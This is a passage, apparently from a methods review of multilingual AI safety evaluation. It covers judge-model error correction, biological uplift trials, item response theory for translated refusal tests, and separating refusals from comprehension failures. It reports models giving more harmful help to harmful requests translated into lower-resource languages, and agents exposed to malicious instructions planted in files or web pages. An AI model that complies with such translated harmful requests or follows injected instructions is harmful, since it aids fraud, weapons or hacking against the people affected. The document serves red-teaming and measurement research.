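An accurate judge cuts the human work by more than two-thirds, while a poor one multiplies it by seven, compared with using no judge. In a language where the judge is poor, the tester should have people mark a random sample and report that result.

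A small test widens the margin further. With 250 answers, the first term alone gives a margin of about 6 points for the better judge and 10 for the worse one, no matter how many labels the tester collects.

Each language needs its own labels, and often nobody has made them. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no public sets of graded answers for Basque or even Spanish. Too few labels can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

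The same paper notes that a tester can reuse labels for another model only by assuming that the judge errs at the same rates on both. That assumption is doubtful here, because a judge that favors polished writing would pass more wrong answers from a model that writes well. The tester should therefore measure specificity again for each model.

The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. In the Japanese HealthBench project, two physicians independently marked the same answers and agreed on only 75.6% of 911 verdicts. Having a third expert settle disagreements makes the labels more reliable but costs more.

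### Written plans in biological uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people, usually by comparing a group that has the system with a group that has only the internet. When the subject is biological weapons, participants often write a plan and specialists grade it, because researchers can't ask participants to carry it out.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known early trial, in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.64), but a trial of 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

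The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a 2026 trial in which 20 novices planned the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some used an early version of Beam, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model. Graders marked each plan pass or fail on 14 indicators, weighted by their importance to success. The difference between the two groups' scores was not statistically significant, and one unusual participant strongly influenced the averages. Beam's developers conclude that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison alone can't establish that, because both models might help equally. Supporting the conclusion would require low scores in both groups, judged against what novices manage without a model.

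Style has less room to affect the grade when the grader uses pass/fail indicators than when it gives an overall mark out of ten. But a longer plan mentions more things, so it may satisfy more indicators by chance. No trial appears to have reported how much length or style affected its grades.

The risk is greatest when one group has a model and the other has only the internet, because the model will probably make its group's plans longer and smoother. Suppose 10% of the plans in each group would work, and graders recognise 90% of those. If they also pass 10% of the bad plans in plain prose and 25% of the bad plans in polished prose, the internet group appears to succeed 18% of the time and the AI group 31.5%. The AI appears to raise success by three-quarters when it had no effect. Correcting both groups with one average specificity would not remove this false uplift, so the tester has to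 measure the graders' accuracy separately for each group.

A grader that rewards language instead of substance would exaggerate uplift, so this error is unlikely to explain RAND's null result. It would be a serious objection to a trial whose only evidence of an effect was graded prose.

Some studies avoid grading long plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 10 people without a scientific background mainly multiple-choice and written questions. It gave longer computer-based tasks to 47 people with scientific training and programming experience. Writing style matters less in such tasks, but multiple-choice questions may contain the clues that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP-Bio.

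### Whether good answers lead to success at the bench

A laboratory trial measures physical results instead of relying on a grader. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in for the virus. All participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with some safety filters switched off. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from counted living cells, checked DNA sequences and measured the amount of virus.

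In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

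The models were chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks, so those results overstated what novices could do with them. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the AI group submitted its first requests sooner, but the two groups asked for the right materials at similar rates. The models' help was fluent but often included incorrect sequences.

Hong and colleagues report no grades for plans, so the trial does not show whether a good written plan predicts success. It was also too small for such low success rates, and with nine completions in total, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. In a smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), one more person finished with ChatGPT than with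 the internet alone, which could easily be chance.

A future trial could settle the question at little expense. Each participant would write a plan before entering the laboratory, and specialists would grade it without knowing the participant's group. The researchers would then check whether the grade predicts how many steps the participant completes, and whether the plan's length predicts that number equally well. If participants who write longer plans get higher grades but don't complete more steps, the graders are rewarding writing instead of substance.

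### Persuasion, where the reader is the grader

A persuasion test should measure whether readers change their minds, and fluency is part of the skill of persuasion. The tester compares the views of people who read the message with those of people who read something unrelated.

A judge model is a poor substitute for those readers because it may favour long, assertive messages that a real audience would stop reading halfway through. Hong and colleagues count political persuasion among the fields where trials with people have often produced results that one would not expect from automated tests. The audience also has to read the language the claim is about, because Telugu speakers' reactions are weak evidence of how well the model persuades in French.

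To tell whether style or information is more persuasive, a tester needs four versions of each message: plain and polished prose, each with and without supporting facts. If adding facts moves readers' views by 4 points in either style and polishing the prose moves them by 1, information matters more for that audience. Someone also has to check the facts, since false ones may persuade just as well.

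### Controls for graded answers

For any other skill, a tester can change the writing while keeping the substance fixed. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives instructions for doing this with a language model. One is for polishing an answer by changing only its word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow. Another is for making the worse of two answers about 50% longer by restating its points. If a judge switches to the padded answer more often than it switches when rerun on the original pair, length is the likely cause.

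| Control | How to run it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-based criteria | Replace the overall mark with yes/no items that each name a fact or step, and have a local specialist check them | The overall mark favours polished answers, but the items don't |
| Planted errors | Put the same fatal mistake into a plain and a polished version of a correct answer | The grader catches the mistake only in the plain version |
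| Matched length | Pad the shorter answers with restatement, or compare answers of similar length | The difference between groups shrinks |
| Style-neutral rewriting | Have one model rewrite every answer in the same plain style, then grade originals and rewrites | The difference is larger on the originals |
| Grading in both languages | Mark each answer with criteria in its own language and in English, and have bilingual people label a sample | One version agrees with the people much less |
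| Repeated grading | Grade each answer several times, swapping the order when comparing two | Verdicts change as often on repeats as under the other controls |

Rewriting needs the closest supervision, because a model may repair a vague or mistaken step as it tidies the prose. Suppose an AI group's plans score 12 points higher than the internet group's in their original form, but only 5 points higher after rewriting. The gap may have shrunk by 7 points because rewriting removed differences in style, or because it repaired the internet group's plans. A specialist has to compare the original and rewritten versions of a sample of plans to find out.

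Rewriting the plans in plain language also removes differences in clarity, so the tester can grade the rewritten plans for correctness and test clarity separately by asking novices to follow harmless plans in their original form.

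## Statistical tests for questions that behave differently across languages

Translation controls, rewording and human grading all need new runs or expert time, but a tester who already has answers from many models in several languages can search them for suspicious items without either. Suppose most items are slightly harder for models in Swahili than in English, but on one item the share of right answers drops from 80% to 10%. A general weakness in Swahili doesn't explain a drop that large, so a native speaker should read that item first.

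School testing has used such statistics for decades. The evidence on AI comes from ordinary benchmarks and refusal tests, and nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A percentage score counts every item equally, whether nearly all models solve it or almost none do. Item response theory (IRT) instead uses the table of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is. In its simplest version,

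P(right) = σ(*θ* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale in logits. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is one logit higher, 88% if two higher and 95% if three higher. Because the logistic curve σ is S-shaped, an extra logit of ability raises the chance of success most on items that the model solves about half the time.

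Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. A second version of the formula adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

P(right) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

If *a* is 2, a model one logit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one logit below it succeeds 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a wrong answer is only weak evidence of low ability. A third version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing, which would be about 25% on a question with four answer options.

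### Why some items must serve as anchors

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is harder in one language than in another for test-takers of equal ability. A lower score in Swahili is not enough to show DIF, because the models may be less able in Swahili.

"Equal ability" is hard to define across languages because only the difference between a model's ability *θ* and an item's difficulty *b* affects the answers. Adding 0.8 to every model's Swahili ability and to every Swahili item's difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that nobody can separate DIF from a real difference in ability without further assumptions. The usual solution is to assume that certain items, called anchors, are equally hard in both languages.

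Wallin and Huang (2026) illustrate the effect of a bad anchor in their review of these methods, *Differential Item Functioning*. In their example, three of five items are equally hard for two groups, while the fourth and fifth are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for the second group. A translation that gave away part of the answer could cause such a difference.

| Item | Real change in the second group | Apparent change with item 5 as the anchor |
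|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.8 harder |
| 2 | None | 0.8 harder |
| 3 | None | 0.8 harder |
| 4 | 0.6 easier | 0.2 harder |
| 5 | 0.8 easier | None |

The three sound items now look faulty, the worst item looks sound, and the second group appears 0.8 logits more able than it is. More data would not reveal the mistake, because both columns fit the answers equally well.

A tester who doesn't know which items are stable can choose the scale that minimizes the total size of the changes. In this simple version of IRT, that means treating the median change as zero. This gives the right result here because three of the five items are stable. If item 3 had also become 0.6 logits easier, the median would be 0.6, and items 1 and 2 would look harder although they hadn't changed. Many ways of choosing anchors assume that most items are stable, according to *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues,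 2021). With real data, a tester can't check whether the choice worked.

Translated tests are difficult for these methods because translation errors usually make items harder, and Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction among the unsolved problems. If a translator made every item one logit harder, the results would look as though the models were simply less able in that language. The methods can therefore detect translation errors that affect some items more than others, but not errors that affect all items equally.

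The best protection is to choose some anchors without using the models' answers. These could be items that native speakers have checked closely, or items with very little prose to mistranslate, like the template puzzles in *XLGoBench*. A tester can also compare items in pairs, which needs no anchor. For example, items 1 and 5 move apart by 0.8 logits in both columns of the table. The comparison doesn't show which item changed, so someone has to read both.

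### A formula for refusals in ten languages

In May 2026, a group at Stanford University applied IRT to refusals. For Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, the "right answer" to a harmful request is a safe response, and ability is a model's robustness against such requests. Their formula is

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]).

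| Symbol | What it stands for | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | A steeper curve |
| *θ* | The model's general robustness | Safer in every language |
| *δ* | How this model's robustness shifts in this language | Safer in this language |
| *β* | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Less safe in every language |
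| *γ* | How much harder prompts in this language are in general | Less safe in this language |
| *τ* | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Less safe on this prompt in this language |

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero by definition. The gap *τ* is the DIF.

For example, in English, a model with *θ* = 0.9 has a probability of σ(0.9), or 71%, of responding safely to a prompt with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0. In a language with *γ* = 0.2 where the model has no shift of its own (*δ* = 0), the probability is σ(0.7), or 67%, if the prompt has no special gap (*τ* = 0). If *τ* is 1.5, it is σ(−0.8), or 31%. The model and the language are the same in both cases, so the 36-point difference comes entirely from how this prompt behaves in this language. The difference is larger for sharper prompts. With *α* = 2.72, the average in the study, the two probabilities would be 87% and 10%.

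*γ* and *δ* are not fully separable, because adding 0.1 to *γ* and to every model's *δ* leaves all the predictions unchanged. A weakness that all models share in Thai can therefore end up in either term. The estimates of *δ* averaged −0.26 outside English, so *γ* alone understates the general effect of language.

Separating *γ* from *τ* requires anchors. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard procedure that removes unstable prompts round by round, no anchors remained. They instead considered prompts with between 5% and 95% safe responses and chose the 40 that differed least from English. They held *τ* near zero for these prompts rather than fixing it at exactly zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that most gaps are small and a few are large.

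The choice of anchors was tested on simulated data in which the stable prompts were known. When the gaps ran equally in both directions, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were unstable, even if half of all prompts were. The method failed when every gap ran in the same direction. With 40% of prompts unstable, 34% of the anchors were unstable. With half of the prompts unstable, 60% of the anchors were, which is worse than choosing at random. About 59% of the gaps estimated from the real data were positive, and a simulation with that mixture gave 27% unstable anchors when half the prompts were unstable. But the 59% figure came from estimates that relied on the anchors, so this simulation is only a consistency check.

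### What the Stanford group found

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each written in English and nine other languages. They gave every version to each of 61 model configurations ten times and collected about 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded. On a sample of 300, two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels 93% and 97% of the time.

The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of them run with four different settings for the randomness of their output. Two settings of one model differed in estimated robustness by 0.04 on average, while different models with similar overall scores differed by 0.47, so the effective sample size is closer to 16 than 61. The researchers repeated the analysis with one configuration per model and got almost the same ranking. Most of the models are small, fast versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku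 4.5, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was only about 3% overall, so its result is based on few unsafe responses. On XSafety, another multilingual test, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, including eight GPT ones. A tester therefore can't assume that the worst refusal rate will be in a low-resource language.

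Harmful requests may lose some of their force in translation, which would make models look safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains the reversal, because it should affect all model families, and GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Translation could still weaken the requests for every family if weaker safeguards outweigh that effect in some of them.

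Another possibility is that Grok looked safer in Bengali because it hadn't understood the request. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to check for this in Grok, the only model family that showed signs of it. The check found incomprehension in 2.2% of responses across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, with the highest rate, 4%, in Javanese. Removing those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The check counted any answer that engaged with the content as understanding, so it would miss confident answers to misread questions.

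Native speakers rated 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. The average gap was 0.58 for the badly translated prompts and 0.13 for the good ones. Translation quality still explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ* across all the prompts, because only 4% of them were badly translated.

Severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme *τ* values. In Chinese, drugging someone's drink became secretly drinking it. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire a car" became a question about warming one up, and its *τ* was 8.2. A model has little reason to refuse that question, yet the judge marked 57% of the responses unsafe, so some of those responses may be harmless.

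The hot-wiring request accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. All seven translations may be bad, or the English version may be the unusual one, since *τ* measures distance from English. "Hot-wire" strongly suggests theft, while a literal description of starting a car by connecting wires might not. When the researchers used other languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average. A tester who finds a large gap should therefore read the English item as well as the translation.

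Graders also contribute to the gaps. Three judge models gave conflicting verdicts on whether a response was safe in 17.7% of cases for the 100 largest gaps in either direction, compared with 9.8% for the rest. Culture may also matter. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American social security numbers. They did not examine perfectly translated prompts with small gaps, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusual.

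The gaps are more than noise, though. When Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data, the formula gave a randomly chosen safe result a higher probability of being safe than an unsafe one 88.7% of the time without *τ* and 93.9% of the time with it. But for a family of models left out of the fitting, a simple table of average safety rates for each prompt and language predicted better than the formula (86.3% against 83.4%).

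### Which item properties survive translation

The Stanford formula gives each prompt a single discrimination value for all languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a November study from the University of Copenhagen, casts doubt on that assumption, at least for ordinary benchmarks. The researchers ran 102 open models on MGSM in eleven languages and 103 on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers estimated the item properties separately in each language, then compared the item rankings across languages.

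They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every language puts the items in the same order. Unrelated orders would give about 0.09 with eleven languages and 0.14 with seven.

| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over six subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

An item's difficulty is moderately stable across translations, but its discrimination, meaning how well it separates good models from bad ones, is barely more consistent than chance. Estimation error is not the main reason for this inconsistency. When Dhar and colleagues split the models in half and estimated discrimination on MGSM within one language, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61. Between languages, the correlation was only about 0.10. An item that discriminates well in English may therefore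 fail to do so in Thai.

To find out whether particular items were responsible, the researchers used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least, and tested the rest against English. On MGSM, an average of 48% of the tested items had become significantly harder or easier, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. On Global MMLU, the average was 32%, but in Swahili it was 69%. These changes remain after the anchors account for each language's general difficulty.

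A scoring program that misreads numbers above 999 in one language would also make particular items look harder, so the figures don't mean that half the translations in MGSM are bad. Many open models descend from the same few base models, so 102 of them probably provide less independent evidence than the significance tests assume. If the anchor items shifted together, the error would spread to every other item.

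Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty better than the others (an average *W* of 0.65 compared with 0.56), yet the science and technology group had the highest share of items with significant DIF (45%), and the humanities had the lowest (24%). This may be because more of the science questions were of medium difficulty for these models, which makes a shift easier to detect. Technical content doesn't guarantee that a translated item is stable, which matters for tests of biology or hacking.

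Dhar and colleagues also used IRT to cut each test in half. On Global MMLU, they chose items in one language and checked how well the shorter test ranked new models in another. The correlation with the full test was 0.88 when the IRT model included only difficulty, 0.78 when it added discrimination, and 0.73 when it added guessing as well. Choosing items by the models' average accuracy also gave 0.88, so a tester who only wants a shorter test doesn't need IRT.

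### What a small evaluator can do

Most evaluators have far fewer models than these studies. In research on human testing, such as *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items*, a "small" sample still means 50 to 200 people per group. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that ETS's strictest flagging rule often missed DIF even in large samples.

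The Mantel-Haenszel test, a classic method, sorts test-takers into groups with similar total scores and compares the two languages within each group. With few models, many of these groups are nearly empty. Zhang and colleagues tried the test on their 61 configurations, and about 32% of the comparisons produced no result.

A simpler method is enough to decide which items to read first. The tester counts right and wrong answers to each item in each language, calculates

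log odds = ln[(right + ½) ÷ (wrong + ½)],

and subtracts the Swahili value from the English one. The halves prevent infinite values when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The tester then subtracts the median drop, which removes the general effect of Swahili if most items are sound. In this invented example, five models answered each item ten times per language:

| Item | Right in English (of 50) | Right in Swahili (of 50) | Drop in log odds | Difference from the median |
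|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 38 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 3.46 | +2.51 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 0.12 | −0.83 |

Item 3 clearly needs review by a native speaker. The models did better than expected on item 5, so its translation may contain a hint, but the difference is less than twice its standard error of about 0.5 and could be chance. These standard errors treat the 50 answers as independent. Repeated runs give a better estimate for these five models, but they don't show how other models would do.

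With few models, ranking the items by differential item functioning (DIF) and reading the worst ten is safer than flagging every item beyond a significance threshold. On a 250-item test, a 5% threshold would flag about 12 items even if none had DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of American school tests, warns that when only about 5% of a test's items are flagged, many of the flags may be false alarms.

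An evaluator who can run several dozen open models on the items can fit the simplest version of IRT, which estimates only ability and difficulty. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) works through the steps in R, including how to choose an anchor. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis with different plausible anchors. An item that looks faulty with every set is a good candidate for repair, but if the flagged items change completely from one set to another, the anchors are determining the result.

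### When not to use these methods

If models solve almost none or almost all of the items, their answers contain little information about difficulty. The agents in the government institutes' joint exercise solved so few of the Cybench hacking tasks that item statistics for those tasks would mostly reflect chance. Adding weak open models would not help, because they would fail the same tasks. Running sensitive weapons questions through dozens of outside companies' models would provide more responses but could leak the questions.

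Simple IRT also assumes that one ability explains the results. In MultiJail, models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others, but in XSafety the evidence for a single ability was borderline. A hacking test may measure two abilities, reading long documentation and writing exploits. If models read Swahili badly, the items with the most documentation will show DIF even if their translations are perfect. Statistical tests can't determine whether that is a confound, because it depends on the claim the hacking test is used to support.

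A tester should not delete items just because they show differential item functioning (DIF). Doing so can remove important content and, in a refusal test, hide the most dangerous results. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in Swahili and complies with the other five, which it refuses in English. Those five will show the largest gaps between the two languages, and removing them would raise the model's measured refusal rate in Swahili to 100%. If a translation has changed the request, the tester should repair it and run it again. If the translation is correct, the request should stay in the test, because an attacker could use it.

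## Telling a safe refusal from a failure to understand

Suppose someone asks a model in Igbo for help with a fraud, and it replies with a paragraph about opening a bank account. The reply is harmless, so a tester who counts only harmful replies will score it the same as a refusal. But the model may have recognised the fraud and steered away from it, misread the request, or tried to help and failed. An output that is wrong or harmless because the model didn't understand the request is a comprehension failure. A model that recognised the fraud will probably still refuse once its Igbo improves, while one that misread the request may start helping.

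Capability tests have the reverse problem. A model that refuses a hacking task gets no marks, just like a model that can't do it.

### Four labels instead of two

A tester can separate these cases by giving each response one of four labels:

| Label | When to use it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines because of the harm, or offers a safe alternative | The safeguard worked |
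| Deflection | The model declines for another reason, such as not knowing the language, or answers a different question | Little either way |
| Failed attempt | The model tries to comply but produces nothing usable | The model was willing but not able |
| Harmful help | The model gives usable help, with or without a warning | The safeguard failed |

Graders need examples of the borderline cases in each language. In the ten-language exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, which is harmful help if the instructions are usable. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct rejections, which can seem impolite, so a grader looking for a phrase like "I can't help with that" will miss some refusals. Gibberish and invented content were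 more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for responses that fitted neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable".

The choice of labels can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 responses consist of 40 refusals, 15 deflections, 25 failed attempts and 20 harmful answers. If a test counts only harm, the model scores as safe 80% of the time. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts deflections as refusals, which would give a refusal rate of 55%. Keeping all four labels separate gives a refusal rate of 40%.

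### What the harmless answers contained

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) measured this on real responses. The study gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly assisted with the request, and a tool for fetching the page. In one experiment, the requests were in English, but the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and the model had to answer in the page's language. A language model then sorted a sample of the harmless answers into four categories similar to the labels above, except that misunderstood requests count as failed attempts.

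| Models | Category | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) | Refusal | 50.5% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 25.0% |
| | Deflection | 8.4% | 25.7% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| | Failed attempt | 28.4% | 39.0% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| | Harmful after all | 12.6% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Four commercial models | Refusal | 76.6% | 77.9% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
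| | Deflection | 5.8% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| | Failed attempt | 11.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| | Harmful after all | 5.8% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 3.0% |

Of the 200 harmless Chinese and Hindi answers from the small models, only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% were deflections or failed attempts. Refusals were the most common harmless answers from the commercial models and from two open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

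The 51.5% figure is the less certain of the two. It includes vague answers with no usable detail, which a model might give on purpose, and excluding them lowers the figure to 34.5%. Nobody checked the language model's labels against human ones. Some of the failures also have nothing to do with language, since 23.8% of the small models' harmless answers were failures even when the request and page were both in English.

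These percentages cover only harmless answers. In another experiment, Nawal and colleagues translated the requests but left the pages in English. The small models' rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% with English requests to 52.7% with requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers, but failures rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%. The models gave fewer harmful answers because they failed more often, so a harm score alone would have made them look safer.

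In the commercial models, the same change raised the rate of harmful answers from 46.5% to 60.7%. These models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. A model can fetch a page without recognizing that the request is harmful, so poor comprehension can make a model less safe as well as make it look safer.

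### Studies of African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in a wider range of models, including recent ones. The study tested harmful requests in English and seven African languages and labelled each response as jailbroken (harmful help), refused or deflected. On average across 16 models, refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six of the African languages, deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, and harmful help rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. A tester who counted only harmful help would have seen almost no change.

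The small rise in harmful help is partly a result of averaging three different sets of requests. The paper gives separate figures for nine of the models, and their average rates of harmful help are:

| Requests | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests from an existing English test, translated | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| The same 100 requests adapted to African settings, then translated | 17.0% | 20.5% |
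| 343 new requests by writers in Nigeria, then translated | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Translating the existing requests nearly tripled the rate, while the new requests worked slightly better in English, probably because Akinode and colleagues had dropped any new request that GPT-5.2 easily refused. If they ran that check on the English versions, it selected for requests that work in English.

Deflection isn't always a comprehension failure either. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, which it must have understood, and 44.0% of the African-language ones. Only the difference between these rates can reasonably count as an effect of language. Some recent models show little change between languages. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, refused 80.7% of requests in English and 79.9% in the African languages. All these rates are approximate, because the judge model agreed with native speakers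 on only 65% of responses.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, relied on native speakers instead. The annotators rated answers to harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and also judged whether each answer showed that the model had understood. The results are based on 120 answers per model and language. Some of them were:

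| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Aya 101 | English | 5% | 60% | 68% |
| | Yoruba | 0% | 25% | 28% |

Gemini and Qwen3 both gave few harmful answers in Yoruba, but Gemini usually refused while Qwen3 hardly understood anything. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, seems much safer in Yoruba than in English. If a model gives harmful help only when it understands the request, then

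harmful share = share understood × harmful share of understood requests.

Dividing the harmful share by the share understood gives 88% in English (60 ÷ 68) and 89% in Yoruba (25 ÷ 28). On this estimate, Aya is no safer in Yoruba than in English. The estimate assumes that a model gives harmful answers only to requests it understands. That isn't quite right, since Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but showed understanding of only 8%.

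The figures for GPT-4o mini show a weakness in judging comprehension from the answer itself. The model scored lower on comprehension in English than in Yoruba, but it is very unlikely to understand English less well. It refused 47% of the English requests, and a brief refusal contains little evidence that the model understood the request. The annotators may have marked many of these requests as not understood.

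### Asking the model to restate the request

A separate comprehension check avoids this problem. In a new run, the tester asks the model to state the request's goal in English, and a grader compares the answer with the original request. When Nawal and colleagues did this, the small models correctly stated the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. The larger open models and the commercial models scored 60.1% to 94.7%.

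Asking a model to restate a request can underestimate or overestimate its understanding. The model may refuse to restate a harmful request that it understands. It may also restate a request correctly when told to focus on doing so, yet misread it when answering.

Comparing refusal rates only on the requests a model understood can mislead, because language affects which requests those are. Suppose a test has 50 blunt and 50 subtle harmful requests, and in both English and Swahili a model refuses 90% of the blunt requests it understands and 50% of the subtle ones. In English it understands all 100 and refuses 70. In Swahili it understands all the blunt requests but only 10 subtle ones, and refuses 50 of those 60, or 83%. It appears safer in Swahili only because it understands fewer of the subtle requests.

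Comparing the same 60 requests in both languages removes the false gap, since the English rate on them is also 83%. But the result then applies only to those 60 requests, which include few of the subtle ones. Matching requests this way also doesn't solve the problem of models that refuse to restate a request, because dropping those requests removes the ones the model is most inclined to refuse.

Nawal and colleagues compared the same requests in English and the lower-resource languages, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. For requests that the small models understood in the lower-resource language, the rate of harmful answers barely changed (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other language). For requests they didn't understand, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. This is consistent with the models failing rather than refusing. Surprisingly, though, they still gave harmful answers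 to more than half of the requests they couldn't restate. They may have repeated harmful information from the fetched page, which was in English, without understanding the request.

Zhou and colleagues report results with and without this restriction. They translated one of two parts of an English request into Chinese or Spanish and measured how much the refusal rate depended on which part they translated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference was 5.3 percentage points in both languages. In a separate check, the model correctly recovered both parts of 70.4% of the prompts. With only the requests that it had understood in both versions, the results were:

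| Language | All requests | Understood requests only | 95% interval for understood requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.3 points (188 requests) | 4.6 points (130 requests) | 0.8 to 9.0 |
| Chinese | 5.3 points (187 requests) | 6.0 points (133 requests) | 1.6 to 10.9 |

The restriction lowered the Spanish estimate and raised the Chinese one, each by less than a point, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The difference is uncertain, because neither original estimate remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhou and colleagues treat the results for all requests as the main ones, for the reason given above. A tester can do the same and report the share of requests understood alongside those results.

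### Agents that can't finish the task

An agent can also understand a harmful request, start on it and get stuck. This happened often in the fraud and data-leakage part of the government institutes' joint exercise. Seah and colleagues gave two agents 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools for sending emails, searching files and so on. There were three kinds of task in each language:

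- In 93 tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. The agent passed if it refused outright.
- In 38, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted malicious instruction. The agent passed if the instruction had no effect.
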